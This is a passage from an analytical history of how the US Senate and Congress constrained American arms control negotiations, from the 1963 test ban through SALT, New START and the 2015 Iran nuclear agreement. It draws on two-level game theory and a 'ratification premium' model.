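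Carl Kaysen, a Kennedy aide, later called this a "high price". The facilities for resuming atmospheric tests alone cost $1.6 billion to $3 billion before Congress ended that programme in 1993. Later presidents also made expensive promises to win votes for arms treaties.

The administration also tried to persuade senators. On July 21, while Harriman was still in Moscow, officials reported that most of the important ones supported the treaty, and Kennedy later sent several to the signing. Some people feared that the treaty would prevent the United States from using nuclear weapons in a war. The CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* records that during the debate Senator William Fulbright, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, assured his colleagues that it would not. Cousins helped run a public campaign for ratification.

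On September 24, 1963, the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, which was 14 more than it needed. The treaty required no inspections and came with a promise of more underground tests, so the large majority does not mean that senators would have approved a full ban.

### Was a full ban ever within reach?

The lowest number of inspections Kennedy is known to have authorised was five, and the highest Khrushchev offered was three. The real gap may have been wider, because the Senate might not have approved a treaty with only five. Conservatives in Congress were already attacking the administration's position when it was asking for seven or more. Khrushchev could have agreed to five and signed a treaty that the Senate then rejected.

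Historians differ over how much the dispute about numbers mattered. Wittner emphasises the misunderstanding, which stalled the talks after Khrushchev's promising letter. Burr and Montford think that other problems would have prevented an agreement even if the governments had compromised on a number. They stress Soviet secrecy, and note that senior Soviet officials took years to accept the openness that inspection required. In its history, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency blames the disagreement over whether seismic signals alone could identify a test.

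Some people at the time thought the Americans were asking for more than they needed. *Towards a Test Ban*, a March 1963 article in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, argued that by lowering its demand to seven inspections, the United States had tacitly admitted that very few were necessary. The cut did have a technical basis, because new research had found fewer small earthquakes in the Soviet Union than American experts had assumed. But it also gave Khrushchev a reason to wait for the number to fall again.

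Burr and Montford's explanation fits the events of July 1963 best. By then Khrushchev was refusing all inspections, so a more flexible Senate could not have produced a full ban that included them. The Senate and the Joint Chiefs may still have prevented a compromise earlier in the year by making it harder for Kennedy to accept fewer than five inspections. Kennedy could gain little by citing their opposition, because Khrushchev had a limit of his own and soon had a partial ban that suited him better.

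Better detection might not have won over the Senate either. Monitoring improved greatly over the next three decades. The United States signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999.

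## SALT II, New START and the price of senators' votes

In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on their long-range nuclear weapons. The first round ended in 1972 with two agreements (SALT I), which the Senate approved easily. The second ended in 1979 with a treaty (SALT II) that the full Senate never voted on. In 2010 the United States and Russia signed New START, which limited the same kinds of weapons, and the Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26.

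Senators influenced what American negotiators asked of Moscow, but they also bargained with their own presidents. Like the Joint Chiefs in 1963, they wanted military programmes in return for their support.

### Henry Jackson's demand for equal numbers

SALT I combined a treaty limiting missile defences with a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, which allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 land-based intercontinental missiles and the United States 1,054. The OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, a Pentagon history, explains that better American technology made up for the gap. American missiles were more accurate, and some carried several warheads that could hit separate targets. But nothing in the agreement stopped the Soviet Union from catching up, and its missiles could carry much heavier loads.

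Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state who favoured large defence budgets, could not defeat SALT I, which only two senators voted against. *The Jackson Amendment* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), by the arms control analyst Michael Krepon, describes how Jackson proposed an amendment that was hard to argue with. It "urges and requests" the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold American intercontinental forces below the Soviet level. The Senate adopted the amendment by 56 votes to 35 in September 1972.

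The amendment gave American negotiators a public reason to refuse unequal numbers. It did not legally bind them, but SALT II would need a two-thirds vote, and Jackson could turn senators against it. The White House had helped create this constraint. A Baltimore Sun editorial reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972) said the administration had supported Jackson's proposal to placate critics of SALT I. President Richard Nixon also let Jackson choose the Joint Chiefs' representative at the next talks, Lieutenant General Edward Rowny.

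Jackson never settled on one meaning of equality. In August 1972 he spoke first of equal numbers of missiles, and later of equal numbers adjusted for throw weight, the load a missile can carry. A treaty could easily pass the first test and fail the second. Putnam advised making clear exactly which deal would pass, but Jackson's amendment let him decide that afterwards.

Equal totals became the American position when the SALT II talks opened in November 1972. Jackson was not the only reason, since the Pentagon wanted them too. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, was less committed. In August 1974 he asked the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, whether the Soviet Union could have the larger total if the United States could have more missiles with multiple warheads. Schlesinger dismissed the idea on military grounds. Jackson's amendment would have made such a deal hard to ratify even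 if Kissinger was right that it was a good trade.

That November President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, met at Vladivostok and provisionally agreed to limit each side to a total of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers. Two years earlier, American officials had put the Soviet total at about 2,500 and their own at 2,200. By those figures, the Soviet Union would have to give up about 100, and the United States could add about 200. But Kissinger had doubted in 1972 that Congress would pay to build up to the Soviet level, so the United States might never build some of the weapons that the equal limit allowed.

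### Carter's proposal of March 1977

SALT II was 95 percent ready when Jimmy Carter became president in January 1977, according to the National Security Archive's *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust*. Carter wanted much deeper cuts. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to its SALT II documents quotes him as "wiping the slate clean" of the packages Kissinger had proposed.

Carter also wanted Jackson's support. They had breakfast in February, and Carter asked Jackson to put his views in writing. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jimmy Carter* (1987), Carter recalled that the memorandum ran to 20 or 30 pages. He kept it in his personal safe and sometimes consulted it when preparing a negotiating position. Jackson was particularly worried about the Soviet Union's heavy missiles, which had no American equivalent.

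In March Secretary of State Cyrus Vance took two proposals to Moscow. Carter preferred the first, which would have cut both arsenals well below the Vladivostok level and restricted heavy missiles, which the Arms Control Association's *President Carter's Admirable Arms Control Legacy* describes as having the most dangerous potential for a disarming first strike. The second proposal was to sign what the two governments had already settled and leave cruise missiles and the Soviet Backfire bomber for later talks.

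The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, had already seen both proposals. According to his record of a March 21 meeting with Vance (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1977), he warned that neither offered a real basis for agreement and that the deep cuts looked even worse than the limited deal. Soviet leaders rejected both in Moscow a week later.

Carter thought the main reason was his public criticism of Soviet human rights abuses. But Soviet leaders also believed he was abandoning the Vladivostok agreement, and the National Security Archive adds that the earlier understandings had done Brezhnev considerable political damage with his own military. Khrushchev had been in a similar position over inspections in 1963. Brezhnev could hardly give Carter better terms, whatever the Senate wanted.

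It is hard to say how much Jackson shaped the proposal. Carter had wanted large reductions before he read the memorandum, so Jackson probably influenced the treatment of heavy missiles more than the decision to seek deep cuts. The proposal suited both men but offered the Soviet Union much less.

In April Dobrynin suggested returning to the Vladivostok levels and leaving reductions to a third round of talks. According to *Memorandum From Robert Hunter of the National Security Council Staff* (1977), each side could describe the basis of the negotiations as it pleased. The talks recovered that autumn, and Carter accepted that the deepest cuts would have to wait.

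### What the Senate gained in SALT II

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna in June 1979. It limited each country to 2,400 launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250. Carter estimated that this would reduce the Soviet total by about 10 percent. Each country could introduce only one new type of land-based missile. The treaty therefore met Jackson's demand for equal numbers and improved slightly on the Vladivostok accord.

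SALT II did not meet Senator Henry Jackson's demand on throw weight, because the Soviet Union kept its heavy missiles. Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Seven years after his amendment passed, he could still argue that Carter had failed to satisfy it.

The treaty's preamble also endorsed the principle of "equality and equal security", but this was hardly a concession to the Senate, because Brezhnev had accepted "the principle of equality" in a declaration with Nixon in May 1972, months before Jackson's amendment. The U.S. Congress (1972) quoted that declaration in the resolution approving the Interim Agreement.

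The attempt to get more than Vladivostok had delayed the treaty. More than two years passed between the failure in Moscow and the signing in Vienna, and US-Soviet relations worsened as the two countries competed in Africa. A treaty based on Vladivostok might have reached the Senate in 1977, when Carter was in a stronger position. Jackson would probably have opposed that treaty too, and Carter's own ambitions were at least as responsible for the delay as Jackson was.

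### Sam Nunn's price

Carter had tried to prepare for ratification while he was still negotiating. By his account, he never made the Soviet Union an offer without the support of the Joint Chiefs, because their opposition would probably have led a skeptical Congress to reject the treaty. Shortly before the Vienna meeting, he approved the MX, a large new land-based missile. He later said his reasons were partly strategic and partly political.

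This won the support of the Joint Chiefs but not of the Senate. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz 2018) describes the White House's search for a respected senator who could reassure the others. In November 1978 Madeleine Albright, then a National Security Council aide, calculated that Carter had to win 20 of the 24 undecided senators. The White House could not win over Jackson, and General Rowny, whom Jackson had placed on the delegation, resigned on the eve of the signing. Howard Baker, the Republican leader, privately supported the treaty, according to Carter, but feared losing his Tennessee seat and came out against it the following June.

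Some senators had objections that military spending could not resolve. John Glenn of Ohio worried that the United States had lost the bases in Iran from which it monitored Soviet missile tests. He put "30 or 35" senators "in the iffy column", according to Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact*.

Carter's best hope was Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat with a reputation for military expertise. Nunn said he would support SALT II only in return for a much larger defence budget. Carter had asked for growth of 3 percent, and in August Nunn and two colleagues demanded at least 4 to 5 percent after inflation. Carter resisted, partly because inflation was high and partly because senators on the left objected to buying more weapons to get an arms control treaty passed. On December 12 he announced an increase of about 4 percent. Five days later Nunn joined 18 other senators in a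 letter warning that America's military position was still slipping.

The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan at the end of December, and in January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty. Kreps and colleagues believe he had come close to winning. They cite the political scientist Dan Caldwell, who concluded that the Senate would have approved SALT II if it had voted in the middle or end of August 1979. Rowny disagreed. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' oral history *Edward L. Rowny*, he put the treaty's support at about 55 votes and said it had been "dead in the water for several months" before the invasion.

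Both accounts are open to doubt. Rowny had resigned over the treaty, and Caldwell was judging a vote that never took place. The Foreign Relations Committee had endorsed SALT II in November by 9 votes to 6, a 60 percent majority that would have fallen short of the two-thirds needed on the Senate floor.

Carter pointed out in 1987 that both countries had kept to SALT II's basic terms for at least seven years without ratifying it. The MX programme also went ahead. The Senate's opposition had therefore helped secure a new missile and a larger defence budget, while the Soviet Union got a limit on American forces that either side could abandon at any time.

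### New START and $85 billion

Barack Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START in April 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and set up a new inspection system. Obama's advisers expected little trouble in the Senate, which had approved a similar treaty, George W. Bush's Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT), by 95 votes to none in 2003. But Democrats held only 57 seats, and Obama needed at least nine Republicans.

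Many Republicans doubted that Obama had bargained hard enough. Senator Jeff Sessions argued that a president who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons could not be an effective negotiator. Most looked to Jon Kyl of Arizona, an experienced opponent of arms control treaties, to decide whether the terms were good enough. Krepon had compared Kyl to Jackson in 2009 because Kyl was trying to define an acceptable treaty before one existed.

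Kyl wanted money to modernise nuclear weapons and the plants that maintained them. Kreps and colleagues count at least 30 exchanges between him and the administration from August 2009 to November 2010. Obama promised $80 billion over ten years when he sent New START to the Senate in May 2010. After Republicans made large gains in the November elections, he added $4.1 billion, bringing the total to about $85 billion. Obama agreed that some modernisation was necessary but said the sum was more than he would have chosen.

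Kyl withdrew his support that month anyway. Obama kept the offer open and won over Bob Corker, a Tennessee Republican who was also more conservative than the senators whose votes would decide the outcome. The administration also found support outside the Senate, including from former secretaries of state who had served the previous five Republican presidents.

Missile defence was more delicate because the issue directly concerned Russia. The treaty's preamble acknowledged a link between offensive and defensive weapons, and some senators feared that this would restrict American defences. Changing the text would have meant renegotiating with Russia. Obama instead wrote to the Senate on December 18 that the treaty placed no limits on missile defence and that work on a system in Europe was continuing.

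Republicans also tried to add conditions to the Senate's resolution of approval. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists one amendment by Kyl that would have stated that the treaty's joint commission had no authority over American conventional weapons with global range. Such statements let senators record how they read a treaty without asking Russia to sign a new one.

The Senate approved New START on December 22, 2010, with six more votes than it needed. About a third of the Republicans who voted supported it. Russia does not seem to have objected to the modernisation money, nor the Soviet Union to Carter's larger defence budget. If either had believed the extra spending made its own cuts unsafe, it could have refused to carry them out.

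New START expired on February 5, 2026, after a single five-year extension. In September 2025, President Vladimir Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, according to CSIS's *Should the United States Extend New START Limits?* (2025). Two days before the treaty expired, the Russian foreign policy scholar Fyodor Lukyanov told The Trialogue, a podcast, that he believed Russian officials were still ready to discuss the offer. The Senate Armed Services Committee held a hearing the same day, titled *Strategic Competition in an Unconstrained, Post-New START Treaty Environment* (2026).

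New START's expiry ended the legal limits on both arsenals, and no new treaty replaced them. Putin's proposal would have relied on matching promises, much as the two governments had observed SALT II. Such promises don't need a Senate vote, so senators have less opportunity to demand concessions in return for their support. The next president can also drop them more easily.

### Why a dovish president pays more

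Carter and Obama wanted fewer nuclear weapons, and both had to offer a lot for senators' support. Nixon and Bush had much less trouble. Kreps and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which doves can get treaties ratified but must offer senators more for their support, a "ratification premium".

In the model, a country divides its resources between military effort and everything else. Military effort is costly, but it wins the country a larger share of whatever it is contesting with its adversary. Each politician judges the result by this formula, in which both efforts are fractions of a country's resources:

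value = (1 − own effort) + g × own effort / (own effort + adversary's effort)

The number g measures how much a politician cares about the contest with the adversary, so hawks have a higher g than doves. Suppose both countries devote 25 percent of their resources to the military, and a treaty would reduce this to 15 percent. Let g be 0.64 for a dove and 1.44 for a hawk. These numbers are only an illustration, but the formula then gives the following changes in value if the treaty passes:

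| | Adversary also cuts to 15% | Adversary cheats and stays at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Dove | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Hawk | +0.10 | −0.08 |

The president knows whether the adversary will comply with a treaty, but most senators do not. A dovish president gains from the treaty even if the adversary cheats, because a dove wants to spend less on the military anyway. Senators therefore can't infer from a dove's signature that the adversary will comply, whereas a hawkish president would sign only if the treaty were safe. A hawkish senator who saw a 40 percent chance of compliance would reject the treaty from a dovish president but accept the same treaty from a hawkish one.

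A senator who specialises in defence can solve this problem. Suppose the specialist knows as much as the president and has the hawk's values, but would also gain 0.12 politically from defeating the treaty. If the adversary will comply, the treaty is worth 0.10 to the specialist, so the president can win an endorsement with a side payment worth 0.02. If the adversary will cheat, the side payment must be worth 0.20. Other senators can see how large the side payment is, and a small one reassures them that the treaty is safe, even though they know the endorsement depended on it.

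Kreps and colleagues expect the side payment to be military spending that the treaty does not restrict, because an unrelated favour would look improper and make the endorsement less convincing. A treaty may therefore reduce a country's total military effort by less than its limits alone would.

They tested the argument on two pairs of treaties, each with one Republican and one Democratic president.

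| Treaty | President | Main concessions at home | Result in the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon (Republican) | New submarine and bomber, support for Jackson's amendment | 88–2 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter (Democrat) | MX missile, defence growth raised from 3 to about 4 percent | Withdrawn |
| SORT, 2002 | Bush (Republican) | Almost none | 95–0 |
| New START, 2010 | Obama (Democrat) | $85 billion for modernisation, letter on missile defence | 71–26 |

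The longer record is consistent with this. Every major arms treaty that a Republican president signed with Moscow from 1972 onwards eventually received at least 87 votes, although the Senate did not approve two of them until 1990. Of the six that Democratic presidents signed from 1963 onwards, the Senate approved four and rejected the comprehensive test ban, and Carter withdrew SALT II. With so few treaties, the difference in approval rates is not statistically significant.

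Nixon's concessions are harder to fit into the comparison. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs in 1972 recalled in American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The United States and SALT* (1979) that he had supported SALT I because Nixon firmly promised to modernise American forces. Kissinger wrote that the administration was determined to do this anyway, and Nixon had asked for more submarine money before signing. How much a president conceded therefore depends on what he privately wanted, and presidents have reasons to describe a concession as either painful or painless.

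Party rivalry could also explain the New START vote. The Senate was much more divided by party in 2010 than in 1972, and Republicans had an obvious reason to deny Obama a success. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that partisan bias and hawkishness have the same effect in their model, so the vote is consistent with either. SALT II is better evidence for their theory because Jackson and Nunn belonged to Carter's party.

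World events may also have mattered more than the presidents' reputations, since the Democrat in each pair faced worse relations with Moscow. Nixon signed SALT I while relations with the Soviet Union were improving, but the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended SALT II's chances of ratification under Carter. Bush signed SORT when relations with Russia were good, whereas Russia had invaded Georgia less than two years before Obama signed New START.

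The model also treats the foreign government's concession as fixed, so it cannot be used to test the Schelling conjecture, under which a dovish president could use hawkish senators to get better terms abroad. Kreps and colleagues do point out that the tactic is difficult because even if a president brings influential senators into the talks and wins what they ask for, they can still ask for more once both governments have signed.

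### The Senate Arms Control Observer Group

In January 1985 the Senate's leaders, the Republican Bob Dole and the Democrat Robert Byrd, created the Senate Arms Control Observer Group. The United States and the Soviet Union were about to begin new talks in Geneva, and the Senate had not approved any of the three arms treaties that presidents had signed since 1974. The group's members, who came from both parties and included Nunn, received confidential briefings and visited the negotiators but did not take part in the bargaining. Through the group, American diplomats could learn what senators would reject while there was still time to change the text.

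Senators had followed the SALT II talks less systematically. In *The SALT Process* (1979), a member of the Senate intelligence committee described going to Geneva in 1978 to question the negotiators. Vance testified about the talks to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in November 1977, but the State Department removed so much from the public version that the committee thought it was not worth printing.

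Access to the talks did not always make senators friendlier to the treaty, and it could give opponents material to use against it. Jake Garn, a Utah Republican, had been a congressional adviser to the SALT II delegation. Three months after the signing, he attacked the government's record on Soviet compliance in *The Suppression by the U.S. Government of Information Concerning Soviet SALT Violations* (Garn, 1979).

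The Senate approved the first treaties after 1985 by wide margins. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty passed by 93 votes to 5 in 1988, and START I, the first treaty to cut long-range weapons, by 93 to 6 in 1992. But Republican presidents had signed both, so the theory of Kreps and colleagues would predict large majorities even without observers. The comprehensive test ban signed by Bill Clinton, a Democrat, was a harder case, and the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48 in 1999.

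The Senate turned the group into the National Security Working Group that year, and Kyl was one of its leaders during the New START talks. He had ample opportunity to explain his objections before Obama signed the treaty, but he still asked for more money afterwards and then voted against it. The observers could warn an American president about opposition in the Senate, but Moscow had little reason to treat their involvement as a guarantee of ratification. Unlike the fast-track procedure for trade agreements, the group did not commit the Senate to a prompt vote without amendments.

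It was better suited to making a constraint believable. A Soviet diplomat who doubted an American warning about the Senate could compare it with what visiting senators said, just as Helmut Schmidt could listen to Byrd before the 1978 Bonn summit. This would help an American negotiator whose warning was true and expose one who was exaggerating. But senators from both parties would not always agree, and a foreign government could choose to believe the most accommodating one.

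## Congress, the Iranian parliament and the nuclear agreement

In July 2015 Iran agreed to restrict its nuclear programme, and the United States and other governments agreed to lift many economic sanctions in return. The agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), dealt mainly with uranium enrichment, a process that makes fuel for power stations and, if taken further, material for bombs. Iran negotiated with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and Germany, a group called the P5+1, but American and Iranian diplomats did most of the bargaining.

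Both delegations could point to opponents at home. Republicans in Congress wanted to stop the agreement, and many Iranian conservatives thought it gave away too much. Neither legislature blocked it, but in 2018 President Donald Trump withdrew from it without a vote in Congress. Iran then asked for a guarantee that future presidents would not do the same, which no American president could give.

### Two earlier deals that failed

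Each government had recent evidence that the other's domestic politics could wreck a deal. In October 2009 Iranian negotiators agreed in Geneva to send 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium abroad in exchange for fuel for a Tehran research reactor. Hurst (2016), in *The Iranian Nuclear Negotiations as a Two-Level Game*, describes how the deal collapsed in Iran. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad hoped to present it as a triumph, but he had just been through a fraudulent election, and rivals from all sides attacked the deal. Western officials made things worse by telling their publics how much it would weaken Iran's nuclear capability. Iran's Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, backed the deal at first but dropped it when he saw the opposition.

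In May 2010 Iran accepted nearly the same terms in a declaration with Brazil and Turkey. By then the regime had crushed its opponents, so Ahmadinejad had little to fear. This time President Barack Obama's administration refused. Congress was about to pass new sanctions with majorities large enough to override a veto, and the sanctions would have driven Iran from the talks anyway. Obama also had his own reason to refuse, because China and Russia had just agreed to support tougher UN sanctions, which he had favoured from the start.

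### Sanctions bills and the senators' letter

Talks resumed in earnest in 2013, after Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to raise living standards. An interim agreement that November froze parts of the nuclear programme in return for limited sanctions relief. Senators Mark Kirk and Robert Menendez wanted to threaten Iran with more sanctions while the talks continued. Their first bill had 59 Senate sponsors. In January 2015 they introduced a new version, which would impose sanctions if the talks produced no long-term deal, and the Senate Banking Committee approved it by 18 votes to 4, according to the Council for a Livable World, an American arms control group.

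These bills threatened to make failure to reach an agreement worse for Iran, but they were not a ratification constraint because they did not limit what Obama could sign. The threat was most useful as long as Congress did not carry it out, because new sanctions might have ended the talks, as Obama had reason to expect in 2010.

On March 9, 2015, 47 Republican senators led by Tom Cotton of Arkansas published an open letter to Iran's leaders. The United States Institute of Peace includes the full text in its collection *GOP Letter and Responses*. The senators explained that a treaty needed a two-thirds vote and that they would regard anything Congress had not approved as a mere executive agreement, which the next president could revoke "with the stroke of a pen". They added that Obama would leave office in January 2017, while most of them would stay much longer.

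Thirty-four senators can block a treaty, so the 47 signatures on the senators' letter to Iran's leaders were strong evidence that Obama could not get one through the Senate. But the senators' warning applied to any agreement made without Congress, however strict, and they did not offer to approve better terms. The letter therefore made any American offer less valuable to Iran.

Mohammad Javad Zarif, the Iranian foreign minister, called the letter a "propaganda ploy" with no legal value. He argued that governments cannot use domestic law to excuse breaking international obligations, and that a president who revoked the agreement would be violating international law. He pointed out that five other countries were taking part and that the Security Council would endorse the result. The next day he told senior clerics that the letter showed Iran could not trust the United States.

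Wendy Sherman, who led the American negotiating team, recalled in *How We Got the Iran Deal* (2018) that the Iranians sometimes complained they could never sell a proposal in Tehran. The Americans replied, "We have problems at home, too," and cited the letter and a speech to Congress in which the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had denounced the talks.

This is a clear example of the tactic, and the opposition the Americans described was real. But Sherman does not link the remark to any Iranian concession. The Iranians may not have learned much from it, either, since the Washington Institute's *What Congress's Iran Letter Signals About Obama's Diplomacy* observed that Iranian officials already understood how sceptical Congress was.

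### The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act

Bob Corker, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, did not sign the letter. He wanted a law that at least 67 senators would support, enough to override a veto, and had already introduced a bill giving Congress time to review an agreement. Obama threatened to veto it but gave way when many Democrats backed it. In May 2015, the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act passed the Senate by 98 votes to 1, with only Cotton opposed, and the House by 400 to 25.

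The Act temporarily suspended the president's power to waive the sanctions that Congress had imposed. After sending Congress the agreement, he had to wait 60 days if he sent it between July 10 and September 7, or 30 days if he sent it earlier, according to LegiScan's *US SB615*. If both houses passed a resolution of disapproval, he had to wait 12 more days, during which he could veto the resolution. Congress then had 10 days to override a veto. Congress could have blocked the waivers beyond these waiting periods only if the resolution became law.

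This procedure required far less support for the agreement than a treaty would have needed.

| Procedure | Senators who had to support the president, if all 100 voted |
|---|---|
| Approve a treaty | 67 |
| Prevent a vote on disapproval by filibuster | 41 |
| Uphold a veto of the disapproval resolution | 34 |

The Act therefore gave Congress a say but placed only a weak ratification constraint on American negotiators. Obama could ignore a hostile majority as long as about a third of either house supported him. If an American negotiator warned that Congress would reject a concession, the truth of that warning depended on wavering Democrats, whose votes were hard to predict from Tehran.

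The longer review period also gave the Americans a reason to hurry. Two Iranian officials close to the talks told the journalist Gareth Porter, writing in The Nation's *Behind the Scenes*, that Obama needed an agreement by July 9. After that, opponents would have an extra 30 days to lobby Congress. Critics in Washington warned that Secretary of State John Kerry would give too much away to meet the deadline. Kerry let the deadline pass, and the Iranian delegation concluded that he did so to avoid looking too eager. The governments announced the agreement on July 14.

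### Iran's parliament and Khamenei's red lines

Iranian negotiators could not use their parliament for much leverage. A week after the senators' letter, the speaker, Ali Larijani, told reporters that an agreement would face no similar problem in Iran. Government and parliament were "following the same path," he said, according to USIP, and both were under Khamenei's supervision. Larijani meant to contrast Iranian unity with American disorder, but his statement also made it harder for Zarif to claim that legislators might reject a concession. The parliament later approved the agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2015).

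Khamenei was the decisive ratifier, with the final say under the constitution, but Hurst describes him as avoiding permanently alienating any important faction. He stated his limits in public speeches, where negotiators on both sides could hear them. On April 9 he ruled out inspections of military sites, and on June 23 he objected to American proposals that would delay the lifting of sanctions.

A speech like this can limit what a negotiator can concede, or it can serve as an opening position. In his book on negotiation, Abbas Araghchi, Zarif's deputy in the talks and later foreign minister, advises diplomats to distinguish declared red lines from real ones, according to Ynetnews' *Master negotiator who 'drowns the devil in words'*.

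The right to enrich uranium was a real red line for Iran. Hurst cites a survey in which 98 percent of Iranians called having a nuclear programme a national right. Other polls found that most would accept restrictions if sanctions ended and Iran could keep enriching. Khamenei also had reasons to want a deal. The regime had lost much of its legitimacy in 2009, and opposing a popular president would have left him more dependent on the Revolutionary Guards, the military force that had suppressed that year's protests. Hurst concludes that domestic politics pushed Iran towards the agreement more than it held Iran back, so Iran's win-set was probably larger than Khamenei's speeches suggested.

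### Which terms moved

Porter's article is the most detailed account of the last round of talks, held in Vienna in June and July 2015. Porter acknowledged that his two Iranian sources wanted to make Iran look good, and he was critical of American policy. Still, the sources described several Iranian concessions and reported some compromises days before the press did.

| Term | Limit stated at home | Result |
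|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Iranians saw it as a national right | Iran could continue, within limits |
| Timing of sanctions relief | Rouhani and Khamenei demanded prompt relief | Waivers issued early, effective once inspectors had verified Iran's steps |
| Military sites | Khamenei ruled out inspections | Limited access, with disputes settled by majority vote |
| Return of UN sanctions | Congress wanted them to return easily | One government could force their return |
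| Arms and missile restrictions | American military leaders told senators they should stay | Five years on arms, eight on missiles, with weaker wording on missiles |

The dispute over uranium enrichment offers the strongest support for the Schelling conjecture. The United States had insisted for a decade that Iran stop enriching altogether, but Obama dropped that demand during secret talks in Oman in 2013. Sherman thought the change gave Iranian leaders political room to accept a deal. She also thought the United States gave up little, because Iran already knew how to enrich and would continue regardless. Hurst emphasises Obama's fear that the alternative was war. Iranian opinion made a complete halt unrealistic, but so did the 19,000 centrifuges Iran had for enriching uranium.

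In April, Rouhani told Iranians that all sanctions would end on the first day of the agreement's implementation. The Americans wanted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to verify Iran's nuclear steps first. On June 28 they proposed two stages. On "adoption day", Obama would sign waivers and the European Union would pass the necessary laws. The waivers and laws would take effect on "implementation day", after the IAEA had verified Iran's steps. Rouhani could then say he had kept his promise, though Iran still had to act before the sanctions ended.

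The Americans also agreed to a deadline for the IAEA's report on Iran's past weapons research, so that an unfinished investigation could not delay sanctions relief. They dropped a list of 23 scientists and military officers they had wanted inspectors to interview. Iran had objected to the list for reasons that had little to do with ratification. One of the officials told Porter that an engineer who had co-written a paper Iran gave to the IAEA was later assassinated, and that Iran believed the paper had reached Israel.

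Iran gave up Khamenei's ban on inspecting military sites and accepted "managed access", which lets a government hide equipment unrelated to the inspection. If a dispute continued, a commission of Iran, the six powers and the European Union would decide by majority vote. The United States, its three European partners and the EU held five of the eight votes, so they could overrule Iran even if Russia and China supported it. On June 30 Obama warned that there would be no deal without adequate inspections. Porter's source told him the same day that the two sides had already agreed on the text about access. If so, Obama was addressing Congress and citing an obstacle that no longer existed.

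Under the agreement's "snapback" provision, a government that accused Iran of a serious violation could start a process that would restore UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia had given up its power to protect Iran with a veto. The Soviet Union had refused to make the same concession on atomic energy in 1946, when Bernard Baruch proposed it. The Nation reports that the Iranians were displeased with the provision but did not think it worth losing the agreement over. They could respond to renewed sanctions by expanding enrichment again.

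American domestic politics probably hardened the US position on snapback and arms. On July 7 the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs testified in the Senate against relaxing the arms and missile restrictions, and the final text kept both for several years. But the Americans also wanted to reassure Saudi Arabia, so Congress was not the only reason. The Iranians did not value these terms highly either, and told Porter that the embargo had made little difference to their military.

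Because both governments faced domestic opposition, neither gained much from it in the negotiations. Each obtained wording it could defend at home, usually on points the other could concede without much harm.

### Why Obama avoided a treaty

Sherman gives two reasons for not submitting the agreement as a treaty. A Republican Senate would never have approved it, and a treaty would have made it harder to restore sanctions quickly if Iran cheated. The second reason is less persuasive, since a treaty could have included a procedure for restoring them quickly. The first is hard to dispute. On September 10, 2015, 58 senators voted to end debate on disapproving the agreement and 42 voted against, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Congressional Action in Relation to a Nuclear Agreement with Iran* (2015). The 42 could prevent a vote on disapproval, but they were 25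 short of the 67 needed to approve a treaty. Republicans tried twice more that month to end debate and failed.

The House voted 269 to 162 against a bill to approve the agreement. The vote had no legal effect because the Act did not require approval. The review period ended on September 17, and Obama regained his power to waive sanctions.

Hurst argues that Obama's opponents helped him, because the senators' letter, Netanyahu's speech and aggressive lobbying made many Democrats see the vote as a test of party loyalty. Only four Democratic senators and 25 House Democrats voted against the agreement. Ambassadors from the other P5+1 countries also told Democratic senators that their governments would not support tougher sanctions if Congress rejected the deal. Obama was using what his foreign partners would refuse to do to win votes at home, the reverse of the tactic Schelling described.

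This approach made the agreement easier for a later president to abandon. Obama suspended Congress's sanctions with waivers, which a successor could stop issuing without consulting anyone. Congress would have been asked to repeal the sanctions only years later, if Iran complied. The agreement was also an unsigned political commitment, so Trump could argue that leaving it broke no treaty.

Trump had promised to abandon the agreement but kept renewing the waivers for more than a year. He withdrew on May 8, 2018, and restored the sanctions. Sherman wrote that summer that Iran had kept to the terms. Trump's withdrawal was voluntary defection in Putnam's sense, since Congress had not forced him to leave. The 47 senators had said that a future president could do this.

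### Would congressional approval have saved it?

Jamil Jaffer, a former Senate lawyer who was the chief architect of the Review Act, argues in *Elements of Its Own Demise* (2019) that the Obama administration ignored clear opposition at home and tried to keep Congress out. In his view, the votes of September 2015 weakened the agreement's legitimacy, and Trump could leave it more easily because it was not binding. He suggests that Obama could have arranged in advance for Congress to approve the result.

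Jaffer is right that a president would have found it politically harder to leave an agreement that both parties had approved. If Congress had repealed the sanctions, Trump would also have needed other legal authority, or a new law, to restore them. But presidents can leave treaties too. In 2002 George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without asking the Senate.

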